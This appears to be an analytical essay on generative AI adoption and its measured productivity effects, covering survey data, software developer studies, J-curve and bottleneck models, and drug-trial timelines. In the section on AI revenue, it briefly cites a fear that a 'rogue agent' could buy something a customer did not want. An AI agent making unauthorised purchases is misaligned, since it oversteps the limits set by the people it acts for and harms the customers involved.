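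Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer, whether counted from the release of ChatGPT or GPT-2. It reached this level in a little over half the time the internet took if counted from ChatGPT, but in about the same time if counted from GPT-2. The pattern at home is similar. Esposito and Zhang find that 39 to 45% of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2, a level that household internet access reached in its fifth year, PC ownership in its 22nd and electric service in its 26th. This comparison slightly understates AI adoption, because a household counts as connected if anyone in it is, and if 40% of adults use AI, more than 40% of households probably have a user.

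GPT-2 is a debatable starting point because it was a research release that few people outside the field tried, whereas anyone with enough money could buy an Apple II in 1977. Starting from ChatGPT has the opposite problem, since it leaves out the years developers spent turning language models into something useful. If AI adoption is measured from the early research versions, internet adoption should be too. Universities were using the internet long before it opened commercially in 1995, so its adoption would then look much slower.

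The last column of the table avoids the problem by comparing growth rates (r), which on a logistic curve do not depend on the start date. Use of generative AI at work rose from 33% to 45% in 21 months. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, r is about 0.29 a year, compared with 0.10 for computers between 1984 and 1993 and 0.33 for the internet between 1997 and 2001. Internet use at work then stayed at 42% until 2003, and including those two years lowers its rate to 0.22, a little below AI's. On this measure, AI is spreading among workers nearly three times as fast as the computer did and about as fast as the internet did.

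Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs. Their historical figures come from public surveys that anyone can check, but their simulation of the labor market depends more on their own choices. It assumes that AI comes to use computing power 50% more efficiently and that starting a new project takes less effort. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours across the economy immediately fall by 4.6% and take three years to recover. If it arrives over seven years, which they consider closer to the actual pace of adoption, hours fall by at most 0.23% and recover in just under seven years.

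American payrolls showed no sudden drop through March 2026, and Esposito and Zhang conclude from this that AI's gains did not arrive suddenly. This is reasonable for a gain as large as the one they simulate, but a much smaller sudden gain could easily go unnoticed in payroll data. They also accept that their gradual seven-year path would look the same in payrolls as no effect at all, so the simulation shows that a gradual gain is compatible with the data, but not that one is under way.

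### A quarter of firms, nearly half of workers

The US Census Bureau surveys firms instead of workers, sending questions every two weeks to about 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the wording has changed. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The wording then became "in any of its business functions", which also covers uses such as marketing and bookkeeping. On October 19, 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI". *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that more businesses have been unsure of their answer since then, so the last figures unaffected by the new name are from early October.

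Esposito and Zhang report that, under the first wording, AI use rose from 3.7% of firms in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. Under the second, it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The jump from 10% to 17.3% came with the new question, so joining the two series would show a surge that didn't happen.

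If all firms will eventually use AI, the growth rate is about 0.5 a year under both wordings. At that pace, AI use would reach half of firms around the end of 2028 and take nearly nine years to climb from 10% to 90%. But if only half of firms will ever use AI, diffusion would already be near its midpoint, based on the same figures.

Firms' plans have been a fairly good guide to AI adoption over short periods. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 22% would be using it within six months if firms followed their plans. By October, the share was slightly above 22%.

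Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. TechInformed reports an Atlanta Fed estimate based on another survey of American executives. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Census figures with a McKinsey survey and with data on customers of Ramp, a business payments company.

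| What the figure measures | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI in any business function | early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| American workers using generative AI for their job | second quarter of 2026 | 45% |
| Ramp's business customers paying for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms using AI, according to executives in four countries | published February 2026 | 69% |
| American workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
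| McKinsey respondents whose organization regularly uses AI, 97 countries | May to June 2026 | nearly 90% |

Much of the gap between adoption estimates comes from differences in firm size. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 workers each and one with 210, and only the large firm has adopted AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 70% of workers have an employer that does. If a third of the large firm's staff use it, and ten people at the small firms use a chatbot on their own, 27% of workers are users. In the Census working paper, weighting firms by number of employees raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%.

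People at the same firm also know different things about its AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of these surveys. According to TechInformed's summary, the note attributes their differences partly to whether they count firms or workers. It also suggests that respondents may not know what their colleagues do, may disagree about how much use is enough to mention, or may want to sound modern. An owner whose bookkeeper pastes letters into ChatGPT may honestly answer that the business does not use AI. The Census working paper found that workers used AI for their tasks at some firms that had not formally adopted it, and that some firms had adopted it without any workers using it this way.

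Ramp's figure is based on payments, which are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. McKinsey's respondents are even less typical, since 36% work for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The best guides are the Census figures for ordinary firms and the survey by Bick and colleagues for ordinary workers.

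### Who is ahead and who is behind

Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. In Willison's chart of the Census data, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in any function by October 2026, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nine, perhaps because an owner who does most of the work can start using AI without persuading anyone.

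A company's industry matters more than its size for AI adoption, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary of Ramp's data. Information companies, such as software firms and publishers, have the highest adoption rates, closely followed by finance companies, while hotels and restaurants have the lowest. The Census working paper puts AI use at 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists agriculture, transportation and construction among the slowest adopters nationally.

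Health care lags less in adopting AI than the history of medical ideas would suggest. In early October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all firms, according to Kent Applied. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the view that high-stakes fields adopt AI much later than others, because a dental practice that uses AI to send appointment reminders counts as much as a hospital that uses it for diagnosis.

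Bick and colleagues find that AI use is highest among workers in management, business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services and physical work. Clerical staff use AI less than researchers' ratings of what it can do would predict. Bick and colleagues suggest this is because clerical staff have fewer technical skills or face rules about private data. Workers in jobs with a lot of autonomy use AI more than the ratings predict. So adoption depends partly on whether workers are free to decide how they do their work, as well as on whether AI can help.

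Evidence on differences between countries is thinner. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) combines records of how people use Claude with a survey of about 9,700 users. Users in high-income countries estimated the share of their work that AI could do at about 10 percentage points lower than users elsewhere did. Anthropic had earlier found that people in lower-income countries hand over more whole tasks to Claude, even after adjusting for the kind of task. Poorer countries tended to use older technologies less intensively after adopting them. Claude's users may be an exception, but they are a small and unusual part of any country's population, and records of their conversations don't show how many other people use no AI.

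### How much work people hand over

A firm can use AI every day and still delegate little to it. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it to help people with tasks but not to do any task in their place. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives regularly use AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

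Businesses that build AI into their own software delegate more to it than users of the Claude website do. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through its programming interface were automated, compared with about half of uses on the website. Anthropic counts a use as automated when the person asks for a finished result, such as a translated document, and contributes little else. But a company that connects its software to a model has usually already found a task to automate, so the 77% reflects how enthusiastic adopters work rather than how much of the economy's work AI does.

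The June index measures how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, which can carry out long tasks on a user's computer, score 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. A blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude in chat or Cowork, but only one human request in Claude Code. A gap remains when the products run the same model, so better tools can increase delegation even without a smarter model. People who choose Claude Code may also be more willing to delegate.

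Computer and mathematical jobs account for about 30% of the people in Anthropic's survey and a similar share of Claude use, but only 4% of American employment. If AI does much more of the work in programming than in other jobs, an average across Claude's users will greatly overstate how much of the work it does in those other jobs. An average across the whole economy would also hide how much it does in programming.

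Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees could no longer keep up with the results. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote, and many now spend time building tools to monitor the agents. The ratio shows that very heavy use is possible within a few years at a company with its own models, expert staff and a strong incentive to use AI. It does not mean that AI does six-sevenths of the company's work, because an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's.

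### What a free web tool can reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that ChatGPT was cheap to try. It also needed only a web page on a computer that most people already owned. AI's adoption curve therefore starts after computers and internet connections had spread to nearly every desk over several decades.

AI's pace among individuals is less surprising given that it costs almost nothing to try. Counted from GPT-2, the start date Esposito and Zhang prefer, AI has still only matched the internet, so it may be easier to reach than the internet was but no more attractive. But GPT-2 was of little use to most workers, so the seven-year count includes several years when there was little worth adopting. Counted from ChatGPT, adoption has been faster than for either earlier technology, and low cost probably explains a good part of the difference. Cheap access will also speed up the spread of future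 AI, because a better model can reach existing users overnight.

Low cost explains much less about reorganization, which is still expensive. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often required changing people's roles and reorganizing the workplace around AI. The same kinds of changes delayed the gains from electric motors, and companies must still pay for them even when an AI account is free. Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, so the sample excludes companies that tried AI and gave up.

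In breadth of use, AI has clearly spread faster than the personal computer and at least about as fast as the internet. This is strong evidence against expecting another forty-year wait before most people use a new general-purpose technology. Formal adoption by firms is further behind but growing steadily, and the Census figures show no sign that this growth is about to stop.

There is no comparable record of how intensively people used the computer or the internet. The nearest historical measure is the share of American factory power supplied by electric motors, and AI compares less favorably on it. Esposito and Zhang count from the Niagara power line for electricity and from GPT-2 for generative AI. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the power line, while generative AI was saving about 2% of work hours seven years after GPT-2. The 2% figure understates AI's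 role because AI must assist with more hours than it saves, but AI would have to assist with roughly five hours for every hour saved to match the motors' share.

Intensity of use could catch up faster for AI than it did for motors. Bick and colleagues find that people who have used AI for longer use it for more tasks, and that those who use it at work are more likely to take it up at home. They suggest that learning to use AI takes effort once, after which each further use takes little. If so, the broad but shallow adoption of 2026 prepares people for deeper use. But those who started early may simply be keener, in which case people starting now will use AI less than early users do. Researchers can use the survey to test this over the next few years by checking whether people who started in 2025 and 2026 add tasks as quickly as those who started in 2023.

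## Whether small measured gains reflect slow adoption or missing capability

By early 2026, AI was saving American workers about 2% of their hours, by their own estimates, and economists have struggled to find even that much in national statistics. The gains may be small because firms haven't yet learned to use what AI can already do, or because AI still can't do most of the work, as Patel argued in December 2025. If slow adoption is the cause, a much better model will change little for years, but if today's models are the problem, a better one could raise output soon after its release.

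### National productivity

Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity so far. Productivity growth has picked up, but they attribute this mostly to changes that came before generative AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.3% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT was released, which is consistent with their explanation. Growth over the latest year was 2.4%, barely above that average.

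AI's likely effect on productivity is also small. By workers' own estimates, the time AI saves them grew by about 0.6% of all hours worked in the year to early 2026. If they had turned all of that time into output, it would have added about 0.6 percentage points to productivity growth that year. The bureau's first estimate of growth over the latest year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points below its revised one, so a single revision can be half as large as AI's whole likely contribution. Weak national figures are about what such light use would produce, and they are little evidence of what AI could do if people used it more.

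Other factors were also raising output per hour. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the recent improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labor. AI may be behind some of that investment, since companies are building huge numbers of data centers, but building them does not speed up work in other industries, such as processing insurance claims.

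Some economists see signs of AI's gains in the data. Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains were not yet visible in the aggregate statistics, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since generative AI appeared, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Information companies are among the heaviest users of AI, so a real effect should appear there first. But many technology companies also cut jobs in 2022 and 2023 after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which could have raised output per hour even without AI.

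The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* estimates its effect indirectly from industry data. In the main model, AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives, who reported gains from AI and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, reports that researchers at the St. Louis Fed analyzed 490,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and found a surge in talk about AI productivity but not in AI productivity itself.

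Earlier evidence from Denmark points the same way. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied how chatbots affected workers' pay and hours, and the effects were smaller than 1%, according to *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). *AI and jobs* also reports that AI raised productivity by 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in field experiments, but more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, which make up only part of most jobs. The Danish result is good evidence that early chatbots did not transform employment. It is weaker evidence about output, because workers could get more done without their hours or pay changing, and it provides little evidence about the agents that came later.

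### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that productivity might look poor just when a new technology is starting to work, because firms have to spend heavily on redesigning their processes and statistics mostly don't count the redesign as output. For example, a firm might move 5% of its inputs from making goods to redesigning its processes for three years, which would let it make 10% more goods if the redesign succeeded.

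| | Inputs | Inputs spent on redesign | Goods produced | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0.95 |
| From year 4, if the redesign works | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 |
| From year 4, if it fails | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% even though the firm is as efficient as before, because measured output leaves out the 5 units of redesign. In year 4, measured productivity jumps by almost 16%. This exaggerates the improvement, because the firm now benefits from an asset that is missing from the measured inputs. Plotted over time, the dip and the rise look roughly like the letter J.

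The first two rows of the table are the same whether the redesign works or fails, so a dip shows at most that firms are spending on something. The same dip would appear if AI were unsuited to the work. The idea can also excuse almost any disappointing figure, because its defenders can always say the payoff is a few years away. Computers did eventually revive productivity growth after Solow's complaint, but people rarely cite the redesigns that led nowhere.

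Economists who accept the logic still disagree about how large the gains will be. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, contrasts Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for "massive" gains, with Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who looked at the tasks AI models are meant to do and found it hard to arrive at very large gains for the whole economy. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that AI will take five to eight years to show up in the productivity data, compared with 15 for computers. Messer founded an AI company, and the J-curve does not imply those numbers. He does cite a 2025 Census Bureau working paper that found the pattern among early users of AI in industry, so the dip has some empirical support.

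Redesign is unlikely to be lowering measured national productivity by much yet. If firms that produce a tenth of American output all began the redesign in the table in the same year, measured national productivity would fall by 0.5% that year and then grow normally until the redesigns ended. Baslandze and colleagues also found that most firms using AI rent it from outside providers and have invested little themselves. Such a survey can miss staff time spent on redesign, but the finding suggests that many firms have not yet begun the expensive part.

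### Where the extra code went

Programming is a better test than the whole economy because many programmers already use AI heavily. If their output has risen only a little, light use cannot be the reason.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). The company did not limit their spending on AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed did not rise.

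It is less clear how much of this growth AI caused. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, AI use explained an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the growth happened for everyone at once in early 2026. AI may have caused all, some or none of it, so its total effect is between 1.5 and 2.1 times.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to release in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished versions. The two studies are compatible, because pull requests come between commits and releases, and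 He and colleagues did not measure releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage needs both the material from the stage before and some human effort. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes. On their estimates, if one stage delivers x times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the next stage delivers

(0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

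times as much. Autocomplete, the earliest kind of AI coding tool, suggests code as the programmer types and so helps directly only with writing. It raised the number of lines changed by 228%, which makes x equal to 3.28 at the first step. The last column shows what the same formula implies if code became free and unlimited.

| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain in the model | Gain in the model with unlimited code |
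|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% | unlimited |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In a deliberately simple model that Demirer and colleagues treat as suggestive, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, no more than autocomplete already did. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised releases by 20%. In the model, faster coding alone can't explain that increase, so the agents must also have helped with later stages. Further gains then depend on AI taking over more of those stages, such as checking changes and preparing a release.

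It is harder to settle whether AI can't take over these tasks or people haven't yet let it. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer attributes some of the bottlenecks to tasks that AI isn't good at and others to workflows that companies designed before AI existed.

Code review is the clearest case of a bottleneck that an organization could ease. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded by giving much of the work to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. If AI can review this much code with no rise in reversals, other companies that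 still wait for human reviewers may be doing so out of habit. But reversals reflect only mistakes that someone notices soon, and code that nobody fully understands may cause trouble years later.

Some of the difference also disappeared after release, for reasons that may have little to do with slow adoption or missing capability. Developers were adding 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store until early 2025 and about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, but people also have limited time to spend on their phones, so even twice as many good apps would have to compete for the same hours.

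### AI revenue and the wage bill

Patel's argument from AI companies' revenue offers a more direct test. Knowledge workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Messer puts companies' spending on generative AI in 2025 at $30 billion to $40 billion, which is at most 0.4% of those earnings. It is also far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that American companies alone spend on programming labor, according to IT:U's *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*. Revenue has since grown quickly, and Carollo and colleagues note that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

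Revenue can greatly understate how much work AI does, because competition pushes AI's price towards the cost of running it. The company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026. If a developer's pay and benefits come to $15,000 a month, that spending added about 6% to the cost of a developer and, on the more cautious estimate, increased pull requests by about 46%. Revenue would then understate AI's contribution roughly eightfold. Applying the same factor to all knowledge work would raise the figure from 0.4% of wages to about 3%, which is still small.

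Revenue can also overstate AI's contribution, since it includes money that firms waste. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) describes a dinner where a human resources executive reported inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the company had got for it.

Patel's test shows that AI was not replacing knowledge workers on a large scale in 2025, but hardly anyone claimed that it was. To infer missing capability from low revenue, he also has to assume that firms would buy capable AI as readily as they hire people. The case company fits that assumption unusually well. It wanted to double output, allowed unlimited spending and raised its bill per developer twentyfold in nine months, yet it bought tools for its developers instead of replacements for them. Reluctance to spend is a poor explanation for that choice, though it may be a good explanation for low AI spending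 at an ordinary bank. Peck quotes a consulting firm's co-chief executive who sees companies halting projects because they fear liability, for example if a rogue agent buys something a customer did not want. Even that reluctance is partly due to a weakness in the technology, since a bank would have less to fear from a more reliable agent.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Better evidence would come from cases where one explanation predicts a change and the other does not.

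| Observation | If slow adoption is the main limit | If missing capability is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use the same model for similar work | Well-organized firms gain far more than the rest | Most firms gain about the same |
| New firms have no old processes to change | They soon outperform older firms | They run into the same limits as older firms |
| A better model appears | Use and output rise slowly as firms reorganize | They rise within weeks, even where nothing else has changed |

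Firms do seem to differ widely. The New Stack's *Jellyfish AI development study* covers more than 700 companies and 200,000 engineers, using data from a firm that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The companies that used AI most had doubled their pull requests, and the gap between them and the slowest adopters was widening. This is only weak evidence that slow adoption explains the small gains, because companies whose work is easier for AI would also tend to use it more.

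Even within one company, the gains from AI can depend heavily on the work it is used for. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in code that the company had started since 2022. In older code the rise was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The company's tools, budget and managers were the same in both cases. A firm with thirty-year-old software could therefore gain little from AI however well it organized its staff. The newer code also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference.

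According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, a study of about 160,000 programmers found that less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains. If skill with the tools decides who gains, training could raise output without a better model. However, He et al. found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers, perhaps because agents take less skill to use than the tools of 2024 did.

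Peck cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at S&P 500 companies other than the seven largest technology firms. All of these companies could buy the same AI models. If good management were enough to profit from AI, some of them should have moved well ahead of the others by now, though an average could hide a few that did.

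There is less evidence on new firms, though it might be more decisive. Electricity brought the largest gains in new factories built around it. Anthropic is a rough equivalent because it is a young company that has organized much of its work around AI. Wilmers and colleagues report that it produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as AI agents spread through the company. They also report that the same employees produced more over time. The sales figure is the least convincing, because demand for Anthropic's products was growing so fast that salespeople might have closed more deals even without agents. The data come from the company and concern its own product, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of how much AI contributed.

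The new apps also test this. Many of their makers had no old code, no managers to persuade and no review committee. They produced far more software, but more of it went unused, so old processes cannot have been their main obstacle. A fairer test would compare firms founded since 2025, including those that failed, with older firms in the same industry by revenue per employee after a few years.

The two developer studies disagree most about what happens when a better model appears. Demirer and colleagues studied programmers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so that new users could not affect the trend. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then held steady while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the best models it could use, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 replaced them in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same during the period, showed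 no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the improvement came more from better models than from practice. They also cite a study of the coding tool Cursor in which users sent its agent 44% more messages per week after two new models came out in late 2025, with the increase concentrated in complex tasks.

He and colleagues found that developers' output grew as they accumulated experience with AI, and that AI users did not gain more than non-users after any of three model releases. The gains therefore seem to have come from slow learning rather than better models. But by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI, and they could benefit from a better model indirectly, for example through the company's automated reviewers. The company also rolled out each new model some time after its release.

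Demirer and colleagues have the better comparison, but their data end in late December, so their estimate of the jump after Opus 4.5 rests on about a month of observations. Together the studies suggest that programmers who already use AI heavily respond to a better model within weeks, while their company may need most of a year to double its output and rebuild its review process. So missing capability did limit gains in programming in 2025, and part of that limit went away without any reorganization.

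There has been no comparable test in other office work, because workers there still use AI so little. The quarterly survey by Bick and colleagues could provide one. If the main limit is what AI can do, the time that lawyers or accountants save with it should jump in the quarter or two after a much better model comes out. If the time saved keeps growing at about the same rate regardless of new models, the main limit is more likely to be how slowly their firms adopt AI.

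## How far AI can speed up testing, funding and approval

A drug company that adopts every new AI model on release day may still have to wait years for patients to finish a trial and for a regulator to rule on the results. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will shorten these waits or only speed up the work that comes before them.

Suppose AI makes part of a process k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If the unchanged part took up a share s of the original time, the whole process becomes

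1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. However large k gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

If a drug needs two years of discovery and eight years of trials, making discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 8.2. Even instant discovery would leave the eight years of trials, so speeding up discovery alone can make the whole process at most 1.25 times as fast.

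The formula describes how long one drug takes, but patients also care how many drugs become available, and Cowen expects approval to limit that number too. Suppose there is room to test 100 new drugs a year and ten of them work. If AI produced ten times as many candidates of the same quality, the queue would only get longer. But if AI also helped companies choose better candidates, so that 20 of the 100 worked, patients would get twice as many useful drugs even if trials took just as long. Cowen's argument is therefore stronger about the speed of each drug than about the total benefit.

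### Redesigning the trial

Cowen also assumes that trials stay as they are, but AI might change them. AI could search medical records for suitable patients, draft the paperwork, or find an early sign that a treatment is working. The table divides the eight years of trials into invented but plausible parts.

| | Discovery | Finding patients | Following patients | Paperwork and review | Total years |
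|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| AI speeds up discovery only | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8.2 |
| AI also speeds up recruitment and paperwork | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| An early sign also replaces most of the follow-up | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Faster recruitment and paperwork cut the total by about a third, from 8.2 years to 5.4, but following patients then takes up three-quarters of what remains. Getting the total down to 2.4 years requires replacing that follow-up with an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and this is the hardest change to justify. A shrinking tumor is useful as an early sign only if it predicts that patients will live longer, and researchers have to follow some patients for years to learn whether it does. They may already have those records for a well-studied disease, and AI could help search them, but they may not have them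 for a new kind of treatment.

Safety testing has a similar limit. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. AI could reduce that number only if it predicted side effects well enough for regulators to accept its predictions in place of patients, and regulators would want a long record of correct predictions first.

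Some of the usual delay is procedural rather than biological. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the pandemic's start, so procedures can move much faster when governments want them to. The 1/s limit holds for any given s, but s can change, and a forecaster who treats today's trial process as fixed will underestimate what AI can do.

### Weak links in the whole economy

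The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to national output in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They model the economy as a set of essential tasks that substitute poorly for one another. They call these tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output however abundant the rest become.

Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share a of gross domestic product (GDP). In the model, GDP is then multiplied by

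(1 / (1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the result is one divided by the remaining share, which has the same form as the bottleneck formula. A lower σ means a smaller gain.

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, at roughly a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise GDP by just under 20% at their preferred σ of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5 and by 238% at 0.75. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only roughly. These figures hold output from the remaining tasks constant, so the gain would be larger if displaced office workers moved into nursing or construction.

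Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as machines take over more tasks. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is an artifact of the mathematics, but the results clearly depend heavily on the assumed pace of automation.

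Jones and Tonetti base that pace on history, which they measured partly by asking ChatGPT when machines took over particular tasks. They call this measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary. They also find that most historical growth came from using machines for more tasks, rather than from better machines for the same tasks. If automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, American private businesses would have lost 87% of their later growth in total factor productivity.

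*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to weak links, which economists take more seriously than people in AI do. A reply to Jones and Tonetti, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of their approach but predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to happen sooner. This disagreement is largely about capability. A task stops being a weak link when a machine can do it, so anyone who expects capable robots and AI managers by 2035 will find little reason in the model to expect a delay.

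The largest gains may come late, because tasks that still need people would limit output until AI could do them too. If AI did 95% of tasks with unlimited productivity and people did the other 5%, output would be about 3.6 times as high, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks, such as caring for a confused patient overnight or running a kindergarten class.

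Research has weak links too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people still have to decide which hypothesis a computer should test. He adds that weak links can bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay its benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the payments system and shutting it down.

### A day for a proof, years for a car

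On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

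Mathematicians would normally spend months or years checking a proof of this importance. Lean replaced that human checking rather than speeding it up. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean correctly expressed the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is much shorter than the proof. Understanding the argument and using its ideas elsewhere will take longer. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25. It would still fill more than a thousand pages, but it gives mathematicians a more realistic place to start.

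A computer cannot certify in a day that a car drives safely. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has offered robotaxi rides in a few cities since 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). It now provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

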